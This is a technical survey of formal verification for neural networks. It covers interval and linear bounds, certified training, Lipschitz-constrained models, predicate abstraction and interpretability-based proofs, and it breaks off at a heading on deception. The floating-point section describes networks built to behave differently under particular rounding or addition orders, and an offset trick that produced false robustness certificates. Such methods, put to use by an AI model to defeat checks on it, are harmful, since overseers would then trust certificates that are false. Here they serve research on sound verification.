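Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the least computationally demanding verification method. It stores a centre c and a radius r for the range of each neuron's possible values. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give the rule for a layer with weight matrix W. The new centre is Wc plus the layer's bias vector, and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Each layer takes two matrix multiplications, compared with one when running the network, so anyone with enough computing power to run a model can also propagate intervals through it.

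The linear bounds that α,β-CROWN and BuFFeT use take far more computation. Consider a plain network with L layers of n neurons. To bound one layer, the verifier writes a linear expression for each neuron and rewrites all of them in terms of the previous layer, then the one before that, back to the input. Each rewriting multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications, and the whole network needs about L²/2 rewritings. The total is about n³L²/2 multiplications, compared with about n²L for running the network once. In a transformer with T input tokens, each expression can involve all the tokens, so the computation grows with T²n³L².

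This formula allows a rough extrapolation from BuFFeT's six-layer sentiment classifiers, which have a width of 512, to a model of the same design with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The width grows by a factor of 8 and the depth by 5.3, so the work grows by a factor of 8³ × 5.3², or about 15,000. Doubling the depth from three layers to six multiplied the measured times by 7 to 10, while the formula predicts a factor of 4. The table's lower figures use the formula, and its higher figures use the measured growth.

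| | 6 layers, width 512 | 32 layers, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9 million | 3 billion |
| Time per task, rule-based variant | 12.6 s | 2 to 9 days |
| Time per task, optimized variant | 16 minutes | 5 months to 4 years |
| Coefficients for one layer, 128 tokens | 17 GB | 1.1 TB |

The graphics processor that α,β-CROWN used in the 2025 verification competition had 24 gigabytes of memory, according to the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues. The larger model would need more than that, but a verifier can process the expressions in batches or spread them over many processors. Doubling the length of the text would quadruple both time and memory. These requirements are large, but they grow as a fixed power of the model's size, and more hardware can meet them.

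### Bounds that loosen

More hardware doesn't help if the pass produces a useless bound. Suppose a network consists only of n × n orthogonal matrices whose entries all have size 1/√n. With n = 4,096, multiplying by |W| makes every interval 64 times wider, so after 32 layers the intervals are 64³² times their original width. But if each input can move by ε, the change in the input vector has length at most 64ε. Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so no value in any layer can move by more than 64ε, and the final intervals are about 10⁵⁶ times too wide.

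Linear bounds are exact in this example because it has no activation functions. In a ReLU network, they lose accuracy at each unstable neuron. If a neuron's input lies between −r and r, the upper line is too high by r/2 at zero. Later layers magnify these errors, which widens the input ranges of their neurons and makes more of them unstable.

The size of the input region also matters. In Ataei's tests on single attention heads of GPT-2 small, letting the tokens move ten times as far increased α-CROWN's median relative error 24-fold.

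Better lines can recover only part of this loss. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues studied the best convex bound that treats each ReLU separately, a triangle with one line above the ReLU and two below. They solved the linear programs for this bound exactly on a range of small image networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. This hardly reduced the number of inputs that they could neither prove safe nor break with an attack.

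The earlier example y = h₁ − h₂, in which both neurons compute ReLU(x), shows the reason. Even the triangles allow y = 0.5 at x = 0, because they don't require the two neurons to have the same output. Later verifiers overcome this limit by constraining several neurons at once. Here, adding h₁ ≤ h₂ proves y ≤ 0 without a split. α,β-CROWN generates such constraints, called cutting planes, but a large network has far too many combinations of neurons to consider them all.

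### The number of cases

Splitting can remove the remaining error in a ReLU network, but it can require up to 2ᵘ cases for u unstable neurons. If the 3-billion-weight model used ReLUs, with 4,096 per layer for each of 128 tokens, it would have nearly 17 million across all its layers. If only one in 100,000 were unstable, there would be 168 unstable neurons and up to 2¹⁶⁸ cases, compared with about 2³⁰ in the largest proof for the drone controller.

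In practice, proofs rarely have to check every combination. In Li and colleagues' tests of α,β-CROWN, the median query on each of the four networks needed at most 52 branches. A verifier needs few splits or none when the bounds are nearly tight, however many neurons the network has. Extra time achieves little if the bounds are loose. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cut the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds for one group of networks, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, but the set of best networks stayed the same.

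More hardware therefore allows larger passes and a few more splits. Whether a proof about a large model is feasible depends mainly on how fast its bounds loosen, which depends on the network as well as the verifier.

### Proofs about numbers that computers don't use

Most verifiers also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but it actually uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In an example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic because the computer rounds away the 1, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same weights and input can give different outputs. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but behave differently when they detect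 a particular order or precision. All the verifiers they tested missed this.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Yet *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that still assume real arithmetic.

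Murray measured the effect on certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much a network can magnify a change in its input. If the correct class leads by more than this constant times ε, no change of length ε can alter the decision. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in length, far too small to matter. With 16-bit numbers, the changes were thousands of times larger.

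An attacker can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.3 percent of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000. A search found that at least 24 of those certificates were false.

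A verifier can allow for rounding, but then it proves less. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that were both classified correctly and proved robust by Murray's certifier fell from 36 to 17 percent. Comparing the network with a higher-precision run raised it to 27.5 percent. The loss also grows with width. On a physics dataset, it rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points as the hidden layers grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons, although the higher-precision comparison recovered about four-fifths of this. With 16-bit numbers the certifier proved nothing, and language models usually run with 16 bits or fewer.

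Quantized networks can avoid rounding errors that depend on the order of addition. They store values as small integers, and integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers don't overflow. Szász and colleagues note that fixed-point arithmetic makes it possible to bound the rounding error of the deployed network. This approach changes the network to make the proof easier, and there is a precedent for that in device drivers.

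### An interface designed with its rules

Microsoft's older driver interface, WDM, existed long before anyone wrote SLAM rules for it. For the newer Windows Driver Framework (WDF), which includes the KMDF drivers discussed earlier, the teams wrote the rules while designing the interface. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports that when they couldn't express a rule naturally, the designers tried to restructure the interface until they could. SLAM reached a definite result in 100 percent of checks on WDF drivers, compared with 97 percent for WDM.

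The design doesn't account for all of the improvement, since the newer drivers were also smaller, but the improvement did not depend on a better engine. WDF also gave developers higher-level functions for common tasks, so they had a reason to adopt it even if they never ran a verifier.

In 2018, Kai Xiao and colleagues applied the same approach to neural networks, training them to have many zero weights and few unstable neurons. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, they added the penalty −tanh(1 + lu) to the training loss. The penalty is close to −1 when l and u are far from zero and have the same sign, and close to 1 when they are far from zero and have opposite signs. Sparse weights alone made some previously intractable queries tractable, and adding the penalty sped up verification by a further factor of 4 to 13.

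### Training on the bounds

Certified training goes further and makes the verifier's own bounds part of the training goal. In its basic interval form, each training step works as follows:

1. Let every pixel of a training image vary by ε and propagate the intervals to the output.
2. Take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class.
3. Compute the usual training loss from these worst-case scores, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

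The loss depends on both the network's output and how the network computes it. Suppose x is between 0 and 1. The networks 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) both output x, but interval analysis bounds the first between −2 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1. Interval training therefore favours the second, and generally pushes a network away from large terms that cancel. The network can then no longer use such cancellation where it would improve accuracy.

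Surprisingly, training with tighter linear bounds gives worse results than training with intervals. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that attributes this to a less smooth loss, which is harder to minimise. The best current methods mix the interval loss with a loss on attacked images:

loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

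The attack loss underestimates the worst case, while the interval loss overestimates it. Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network only on attacked images. They then train a second network of the same shape, using an attack loss that encourages its output on an attacked image to match the teacher's output on the clean one. The table compares the two networks. "Withstood attack" is the share of images on which a strong set of attacks failed, and "certified" is the share that α,β-CROWN proved robust.

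| Images and ε | Teacher, ordinary accuracy | Certified training, ordinary accuracy | Withstood attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Digits (MNIST), 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

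For the teachers, α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, so Melis and colleagues put their certified accuracy at about zero. Ten images are a small sample, but the difference from 65 percent for a CIFAR-10 network of exactly the same size is too large to be chance. The last two columns are close together after certified training, which means the verifier misses at most about 3 percent of images that might be provable. The main obstacle is then the network's lower accuracy rather than loose bounds.

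On digits, the loss of ordinary accuracy is negligible. On CIFAR-10 with the larger ε, the network loses 20 percentage points of ordinary accuracy compared with its teacher, and still can be certified on only about a third of the images. Progress on this task has nearly stopped. Plain interval training, the oldest of these methods, certifies 35.3 percent when carefully tuned, half a point less than the new method. SortNet, a special architecture, reaches 40.4 percent.

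Published figures in this field are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found that researchers commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images. When the three chose the settings using separate images instead, every method they examined on CIFAR-10 did worse.

### Limiting sensitivity by design

Another approach is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound for any network, but the bound is usually far too high for an ordinary one. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using orthogonal matrices throughout. Orthogonal matrices made intervals explode in the example above, but they never increase the length of a change. The activation function replaces some values with their absolute values, which doesn't increase distances either. The product of the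 constants is therefore 1 at any depth, and one ordinary run of the network is enough to certify an image, because the lead of the top class shows how large a change the decision can withstand.

Hu and colleagues trained such networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The larger one has about 15 times as many parameters as VGG-16. It classified 57.0 percent of images correctly and had certificates for 41.2 percent against changes of length up to 36/255. Certified accuracy kept rising with width, so a large parameter count does not by itself prevent certification.

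The accuracy is low for ImageNet, where ordinary classifiers exceed 80 percent. The certificates also cover only very small changes. In a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of length 36/255 could alter one colour value by 36 of its 255 levels, or all of them by less than a tenth of a level each. For changes of length 1, ordinary accuracy was 41.0 percent and certified accuracy 22.4 percent. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, though Hu and colleagues trained the networks with 16-bit numbers.

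The network does not use attention because there is no straightforward way to control attention's Lipschitz constant. Instead, it mixes information between parts of an image by shifting some values to neighbouring positions, which preserves lengths exactly.

### What it cost on language models

Some text classifiers have also been trained to be verified. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers edits to a text, measured by the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Standard training gave only small certified distances. The remedy was to divide each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant during training, which keeps every layer's constant at 1.

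In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) made the closest attempt on a model that generates text. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so they changed how it scales its scores and kept its inputs bounded. They also removed layer normalization. A standard transformer adds each layer's input to its output, which can double the bound at every layer even if the layer itself has a constant of 1. With N layers, they instead added (N − 1)/N of the input to 1/N of the output. They also limited the size of every weight matrix after each training step.

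On a small scale this cost nothing visible. A transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, kept its Lipschitz constant below 2 and had a lower loss than a published baseline, though that baseline may have been poorly tuned. With 145 million parameters and text from the internet, the price was high:

| Model | Bound on Lipschitz constant | Correct next tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
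| Standard baseline | none | 39.4% | 3.28 |
| Strict weight limit | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| Weight limit 8 times looser | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| Weight limit 16 times looser | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.28 |

A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 5.05 is equivalent to choosing among about 156. The last model matched the baseline only after training on four times as much text. Its bound is useless for certification because the changes it could cover are smaller than any positive number 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

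That model's true sensitivity is probably far lower than its bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, which is far from the worst case the bound allows. Newhouse and colleagues mention tighter methods of analysis, which might show this. They did not report how many next-token predictions the strict model's bound of 10 could certify. So far, the only language model of this size with a small enforced bound gets about half as many tokens right as an ordinary one, and the model that matches ordinary accuracy has no usable bound.

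## What could serve as predicates in a large network

SLAM could prove drivers correct because a few predicates, most of them based on conditions in the code, decided whether a driver obeyed a rule. Anyone who wants to leave most of a network out of a proof has no such code to draw on and needs other facts, which would have to share three properties with SLAM's predicates:

- A tool can find them automatically.
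- They give a sound abstraction, so a proof about the simplified network holds for the real one.
- A few of them are enough.

### Neuron signs and regions of input space

Branch and bound splits on the signs of neuron inputs. In a ReLU network, these signs pass the first two tests, and they pass the third when the bounds are already tight. The signs are less informative in many language models. For example, GPT-2's feedforward layers use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so fixing the sign of a neuron's input doesn't make the neuron linear.

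Regions of input space pass the same two tests, but a few regions are enough only when the network has few inputs or the region being verified is small. The problem is worse for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that can run the model but not look inside it may have to try every text in the set being verified. The paper concludes that practical verification needs input sets whose structure a finite abstraction can use.

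### Predicates about the system a network controls

When a network controls another system, the predicates can describe that system instead of the network. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) applied CEGAR to this case. Its networks, called policies, choose actions in planning problems, such as which block to move next. The state of the problem is a list of bounded whole numbers, and a predicate is a condition on these numbers, such as x ≤ 7.

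As before, an abstract step needs one corresponding real step, but now the network must also choose the action that causes that real step. The abstraction therefore leaves out anything the system could do that the network never causes. Each check concerns a single decision, so the solver needs only one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking needs a copy for every step of the run.

A reported violation can now be spurious for two reasons. The system may be unable to follow the reported path, in which case the tool works backwards along it and adds predicates, much as SLAM2 does. Or the system could follow the path, but the network would choose a different action in one of the states. The ideal new predicate would separate the states where the network chooses the path's action from those where it doesn't. Vinzent and colleagues leave that problem open and use a simpler method.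 They take the state where the network chooses a different action and compare it with a concrete state in the same abstract state where the network chooses the path's action. If x is 2 in the first and 4 in the second, the tool adds the predicate x < 4.

One experiment tested two refinement methods on 27 neural network policies for stacking blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With a limit of 12 hours per policy, the better method proved 14 policies safe, found violations in six and did not settle seven. When the networks were translated into the input language of nuXmv, a general model checker, none of its algorithms proved any policy safe, and its version of IC3 did not finish on any of them.

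The table shows the three block-stacking tasks on which the tool proved that the policies of all three sizes are safe. "With costs" means the policy accounts for the cost of moves.

| Task | Predicates with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 19, 20, 20 | 9 s, 13 s, 82 s |
| 6 blocks | 40, 38, 34 | 255 s, 281 s, 5,934 s |
| 4 blocks, with costs | 26, 26, 29 | 370 s, 604 s, 25,082 s |

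The number of predicates depended on the task and hardly at all on the size of the network. This is the closest parallel to SLAM among the candidates, because the tool found a few sufficient facts automatically and the abstraction was sound. But running time rose steeply with the size of the network, because each abstract step requires the solver to answer an ordinary verification query about whether the network can choose a certain action anywhere in a region of states. Predicates about the surroundings reduce the number of these queries but don't make any of them easier, and even one is infeasible for a large transformer.

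Vinzent and colleagues also put a limit of around 80 on the number of predicates, although two proofs for the sliding-tile puzzle used 123 and 128 and took over 11 hours each. *VESPA* (2026) cites a 2024 extension of the method, but that extension concerns policies made of decision trees. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the most mature tools still check single decisions without checking what happens afterwards.

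### Features as an abstraction of a layer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a network performs internally. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's vector from a small selection of "features". One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features for vectors with 768 entries, and only a few are active on any token. A language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. The whole process is automatic, and it produces labels such as "mold growth and health implications", which resemble predicates about the text.

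The autoencoder only approximates the layer, so its features do not automatically give a sound abstraction. Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded the error for GPT-2 in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. For each layer, they took a region around the layer's vectors for a sentence and for versions of it with synonyms. Their verifier then computed a number δ such that every entry of the rebuilt vector is within δ of the original throughout the region. Adding an interval of ±δ to every entry would make the autoencoder over-approximate the layer there, much as CORA's intervals cover the neurons it removes.

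The certified δ for layer 1 was below 1, but GPT-2's own vectors differed by that much when the wording changed. The certified error was larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger real errors there, so loose bounds do not fully explain the increase.

In layer 6, training the autoencoder on the verifier's bounds cut the certified error by about 90 percent and the average number of active features by 81 percent, to 13.9. Yet the verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features on a sentence that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token in 21 percent of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

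Each of these guarantees covers only one layer. To join them, the verifier would have to prove that each block's output region fits inside the region assumed for the next block. Ladner and Althoff have not proved this, and at layer 6 their region was about five times too small.

### Circuits, and how few parts a behaviour needs

A circuit is a part of a network that produces a certain behaviour by itself while the rest is held at fixed values. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs, which gives little evidence about the inputs in between. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured this limitation in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* by comparing two ways of finding circuits. Both removed components one by one from small image networks, as long as the outputs stayed within a tolerance of the original network's. One checked the outputs on samples, and the other used α,β-CROWN to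 prove that they stayed within the tolerance for a whole region around the images.

Only 46.5 percent of the circuits found by sampling on CIFAR-10 stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, and only 9.5 percent did on images from a taxiing aircraft. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 convolutional filters on CIFAR-10 compared with 16, but finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. A sound circuit can therefore be small, but the verifier has to bound the full network to certify it. This means the circuit can shorten later proofs about the same region but not the first one.

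The best evidence that a few facts can decide a language model's behaviour comes from models trained to work that way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine connections. Two of its neurons function as predicates. One detects quotation marks, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.

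A second circuit tracks whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer text should dilute this average, so they gave the model longer lists, and it closed them incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so understanding a sparse model helped find a real violation in ordinary ones.

At equal loss, circuits in ordinary dense models were about 16 times larger than in sparse models. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is an unsolved problem.

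In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a predicate for every weight. They set the weight to zero, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those passages. A function passes if restoring the weight only where the function is true recovers at least three-quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most a quarter. The function must also work on new text.

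By this test, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model have a reliable description. In another pair of models with the same architecture, the share was 9.6 percent for the sparse model and 1.5 percent for the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model, it was 0.4 percent. Even a function that passes can miss a quarter of the weight's effect, so it is a hypothesis about the network, not yet an abstraction of it.

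Features leave a lot unexplained in dense models too. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. The strongest feature supplied only 30 percent of a typical neuron's input, measured by absolute size. Replacing the first layer's output with the crosscoder's reconstruction preserved over 90 percent of that layer's contribution to the model's performance, but doing the same for the last layer preserved only 13 percent. Adding a penalty during training raised the strongest feature's share to 80 percent but increased the reconstruction error by a fifth.

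### Automata extracted from transformers

Model checkers already have good methods for automata, machines with a fixed number of states that read a text one token at a time. Agarwal and colleagues propose converting a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton. This kind of automaton keeps a short list of numbers as its state and multiplies it by a matrix specific to each token it reads. Their method fills a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, a weighted automaton whose state is a list of r numbers gives the same outputs.

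This is automatic in principle, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, it would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer.

The number of states is also a problem. Suppose an attention head gives every token equal weight and outputs the share of tokens that are opening brackets, much like the head in the nested-list circuit. On a bracket followed by n other tokens, the output is 1/(n + 1). The table for these texts is a Hilbert matrix, which has full rank at every size, so an exact automaton needs more states as the texts get longer. A few states can approximate the head closely on texts of limited length, but a sound proof must account for the error. The theorem by Agarwal and colleagues bounds that error only up to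 an unspecified factor.

### Compact proofs

An explanation can also shorten a proof without replacing any part of the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no feedforward part. The paper seeks to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. It measures the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

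All the models work the same way. The attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number increases by one, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For the sequence 10, 48, 50, 3, the weight on 50 is about 12 times the weight on 48, and 10 and 3 get almost none. So 50 gets about 92 percent of the weight, and the model returns it.

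The longest proof uses none of this and consists of running the model on every sequence. A much shorter one uses the structure of attention. For a given last number and wrong answer, the right answer's lead is, up to a positive factor, a sum with one term for each position. If a sequence contains two numbers besides the largest and the last, replacing the one with the higher term by a copy of the one with the lower term never increases the sum. So if the model is right on these simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. The order of the numbers has a small effect, and the proof assumes the worst order. This leaves only sequences with at most three different numbers to check.

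Still shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers by finding the worst case for different parts of the calculation separately. This can combine cases that never occur together. For example, suppose y is a whole number from 0 to 10, z is 0 or 1, and we add y and z − y. The sum equals z, so its minimum is 0. Taking the two minimums separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because y is 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. We can fix this by moving the average of the second part over z, which is 0.5 − y, into the first part. The parts become 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their separate minimums add up to 0. Someone who knows how the model works can tell where this helps, because they know which quantities vary a lot and which hardly vary.

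| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with the averaging step | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points. The short proofs generally gave better bounds for models that fit the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations by their accuracy and simplicity.

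### Small effects that add up

The explanation leaves out parts of the model that barely matter, such as the effect of a number's position on the attention scores. When Gross and colleagues removed that effect, the average accuracy changed only from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. A proof still has to bound the effect, whereas SLAM could leave the buffers and the counter out of the spinlock proof without any error.

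These small effects become a problem when they combine. The attention scores come from a product of four learned matrices, and one pattern, the size of the number, accounts for nearly all of that product. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. Multiplying the matrices first and then keeping only this pattern produces a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately saves work but leaves a small error in each, and the proof must then allow for the worst possible combination of these errors. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too loose for the proof to guarantee anything.

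This happened within a single attention head. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how the error grows with depth. Its method derives a proof from a crosscoder, so nobody has to write one by hand for each model. If a layer has a Lipschitz constant of K, the error after that layer is at most K times the previous error, plus whatever the features fail to explain in that layer. With K = 2 and the same unexplained amount in each of 12 layers, the final bound is 4,095 times that amount. The bounds were informative within a single feedforward layer but too loose to prove anything for the full story model.

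### Finding a short proof and having one to find

The strongest reply to these results is that people have searched for good abstractions mostly by hand, and AI systems can now search much harder. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days. AI systems have also found proofs of open problems. So a proof about a network is no longer out of reach just because it would fill thousands of pages.

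AI also suits this task because a separate program can check its suggestions, as in NeuroAbs. For example, a language model can propose loop invariants, and a solver can reject the wrong ones. Rümmer lists three conditions for a loop invariant. It must be true when the loop starts, each pass must preserve it, and it must imply the desired result at the end. In the Fibonacci function, a ≥ 0 is always true but fails the second condition, since a pass that starts with a = 0 and b = −1 ends with a = −1. The stronger statement that both a and b are at least 0 meets all three.

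Ladner and Althoff want to join regions of the same form from layer to layer. The first region must contain the inputs, each block must map its region into the next, and the last region must satisfy the property. An AI system could propose the regions, and a verifier could check each block. Ladner and Althoff have already used AI tools to write computer-checked proofs for the steps their method adds to an existing verifier.

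But a better search helps only if there is a short proof to find. The classification had one, in the sense that mathematicians had already written it down, and the new proofs of open problems also concern objects with a lot of known structure. A network's weights aren't guaranteed to have such structure. Proving robustness is coNP-complete, so unless NP = coNP, in every proof system the shortest proofs of some true robustness properties grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

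That is a worst-case result, and for trained networks the evidence is indirect. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up across layers. The errors may just happen to cancel, and a proof would then have to calculate the cancellation number by number. However, an AI system's proof can be long by human standards and doesn't have to be readable. A computer could handle a proof with 2⁵⁰ operations, but not one that has to consider 2¹⁶⁸ cases separately. Nobody has shown whether the typical property of a large transformer has a proof short enough for a computer, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

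Retraining can change the answer because it changes the network the proof is about. So far, though, verification-aware training has changed only GPT-2's autoencoder, not GPT-2 itself, and getting the smaller circuits required training a new, less efficient language model.

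## What is to be proved: driver rules and properties of language models

However good its search for proofs becomes, a refinement loop can't detect a violation until someone has formally defined what counts as one. If the system interacts with anything else, the loop also needs a model of that environment to determine which runs can really happen. For drivers, Microsoft's staff wrote both the definitions and the models by hand.

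### Writing the rules for drivers

SLAM's rules are small programs in a C-like language called SLIC. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* lists three parts of a rule:

- state variables, such as one that records whether a lock is free
- event handlers, which run when the driver calls certain functions or returns from them, and which update the variables or report an error
- annotations that tie the rule to particular objects in the program.

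The handlers can read the driver's data but not change it, so adding a rule doesn't affect what the driver does. Such rules cover only a narrow part of correctness, since a printer driver could satisfy all of them and still print the wrong page.

The model of Windows has two layers, a harness and a set of stubs. The harness is the main procedure. Most rules apply to each of the driver's functions separately, so the harness calls just one, chosen arbitrarily. For rules about sequences of calls, it calls several functions in a row, choosing each arbitrarily. The stubs replace Windows functions. If the real function reports success or failure, the stub usually returns either one arbitrarily, so the driver has to handle both. If the real function allocates memory, the stub returns one of a few objects that the harness has prepared. Ideally a stub allows everything the real function can do, but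 the refinement loop doesn't check this. For instance, SLAM assumed that pointers from Windows never refer to the same object, which caused it to miss 88 defects.

The team had to research what the rules should be. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) reports that the Windows Driver Model had more than 800 functions. To write the rules for requests that Windows passes to a driver, one researcher pieced together a diagram of a request's legal states from scattered documentation and parts of the Windows source code. With these rules, the team found five previously unknown bugs. When SLAM reported a possible bug, two Windows experts either confirmed it or explained why it was a false alarm, and the team used the explanations to correct the rules. By early 2004, six people were working full-time on Static Driver Verifier.

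At about that stage, a senior manager remarked, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." In 2007 the SDV team wrote guidelines for rule writing and passed the work to two software engineers with no background in verification. Every summer intern who followed wrote rules that found real bugs. Verification experts wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in SDV 2.0. Engineers and interns without such experience wrote the other 150 or revised them from earlier drafts.

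The effort was worthwhile because Microsoft could reuse each rule on thousands of drivers that share the same interface. Language models have the same advantage. A formal definition of dangerous help, for example, could apply to every chatbot, so writing one might be worth years of work. But nobody knows what the definition should say.

### What the existing network properties mean

The collision-avoidance networks, ACAS Xu, have properties that an engineer can read and judge. Each property gives ranges for quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft, and a condition that the network's advice must meet. A proof covers every situation within those ranges, but it doesn't establish that the aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on the sensors, how both aircraft move, and what the network advises next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024)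 distinguishes properties of a system's outputs from properties of the outcomes. A verifier needs a world model to prove anything about outcomes. A world model is a mathematical description of how the outputs affect the surroundings, and SDV's harness and stubs are a small example.

Local robustness has less to do with real behaviour. A proof shows that the label stays the same within a distance ε of one particular image. It doesn't establish whether that label is correct or how the network labels images outside that distance. It also doesn't cover many changes that people would consider trivial. Moving a black-and-white drawing one pixel to the left changes some pixels from black to white, the largest change possible, but the CIFAR-10 proofs described earlier allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 of 255 levels.

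A proof about the region around a word's embedding mostly covers inputs that can't occur, because a user can only enter tokens and the region may contain few other tokens' embeddings or none. The proof shows that the classifier is stable around that word, but the classification could still change if the word were replaced with a synonym, whose embedding may lie far outside the region.

A property is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for the network inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Engineers can define a collision in terms of positions and speeds, though nobody can define which pixels show a pedestrian. A proof would then need a model of how the car's surroundings produce its camera images, so the difficulty moves from defining the property to modeling the world.

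### Why deception and dangerous help have no formal definition

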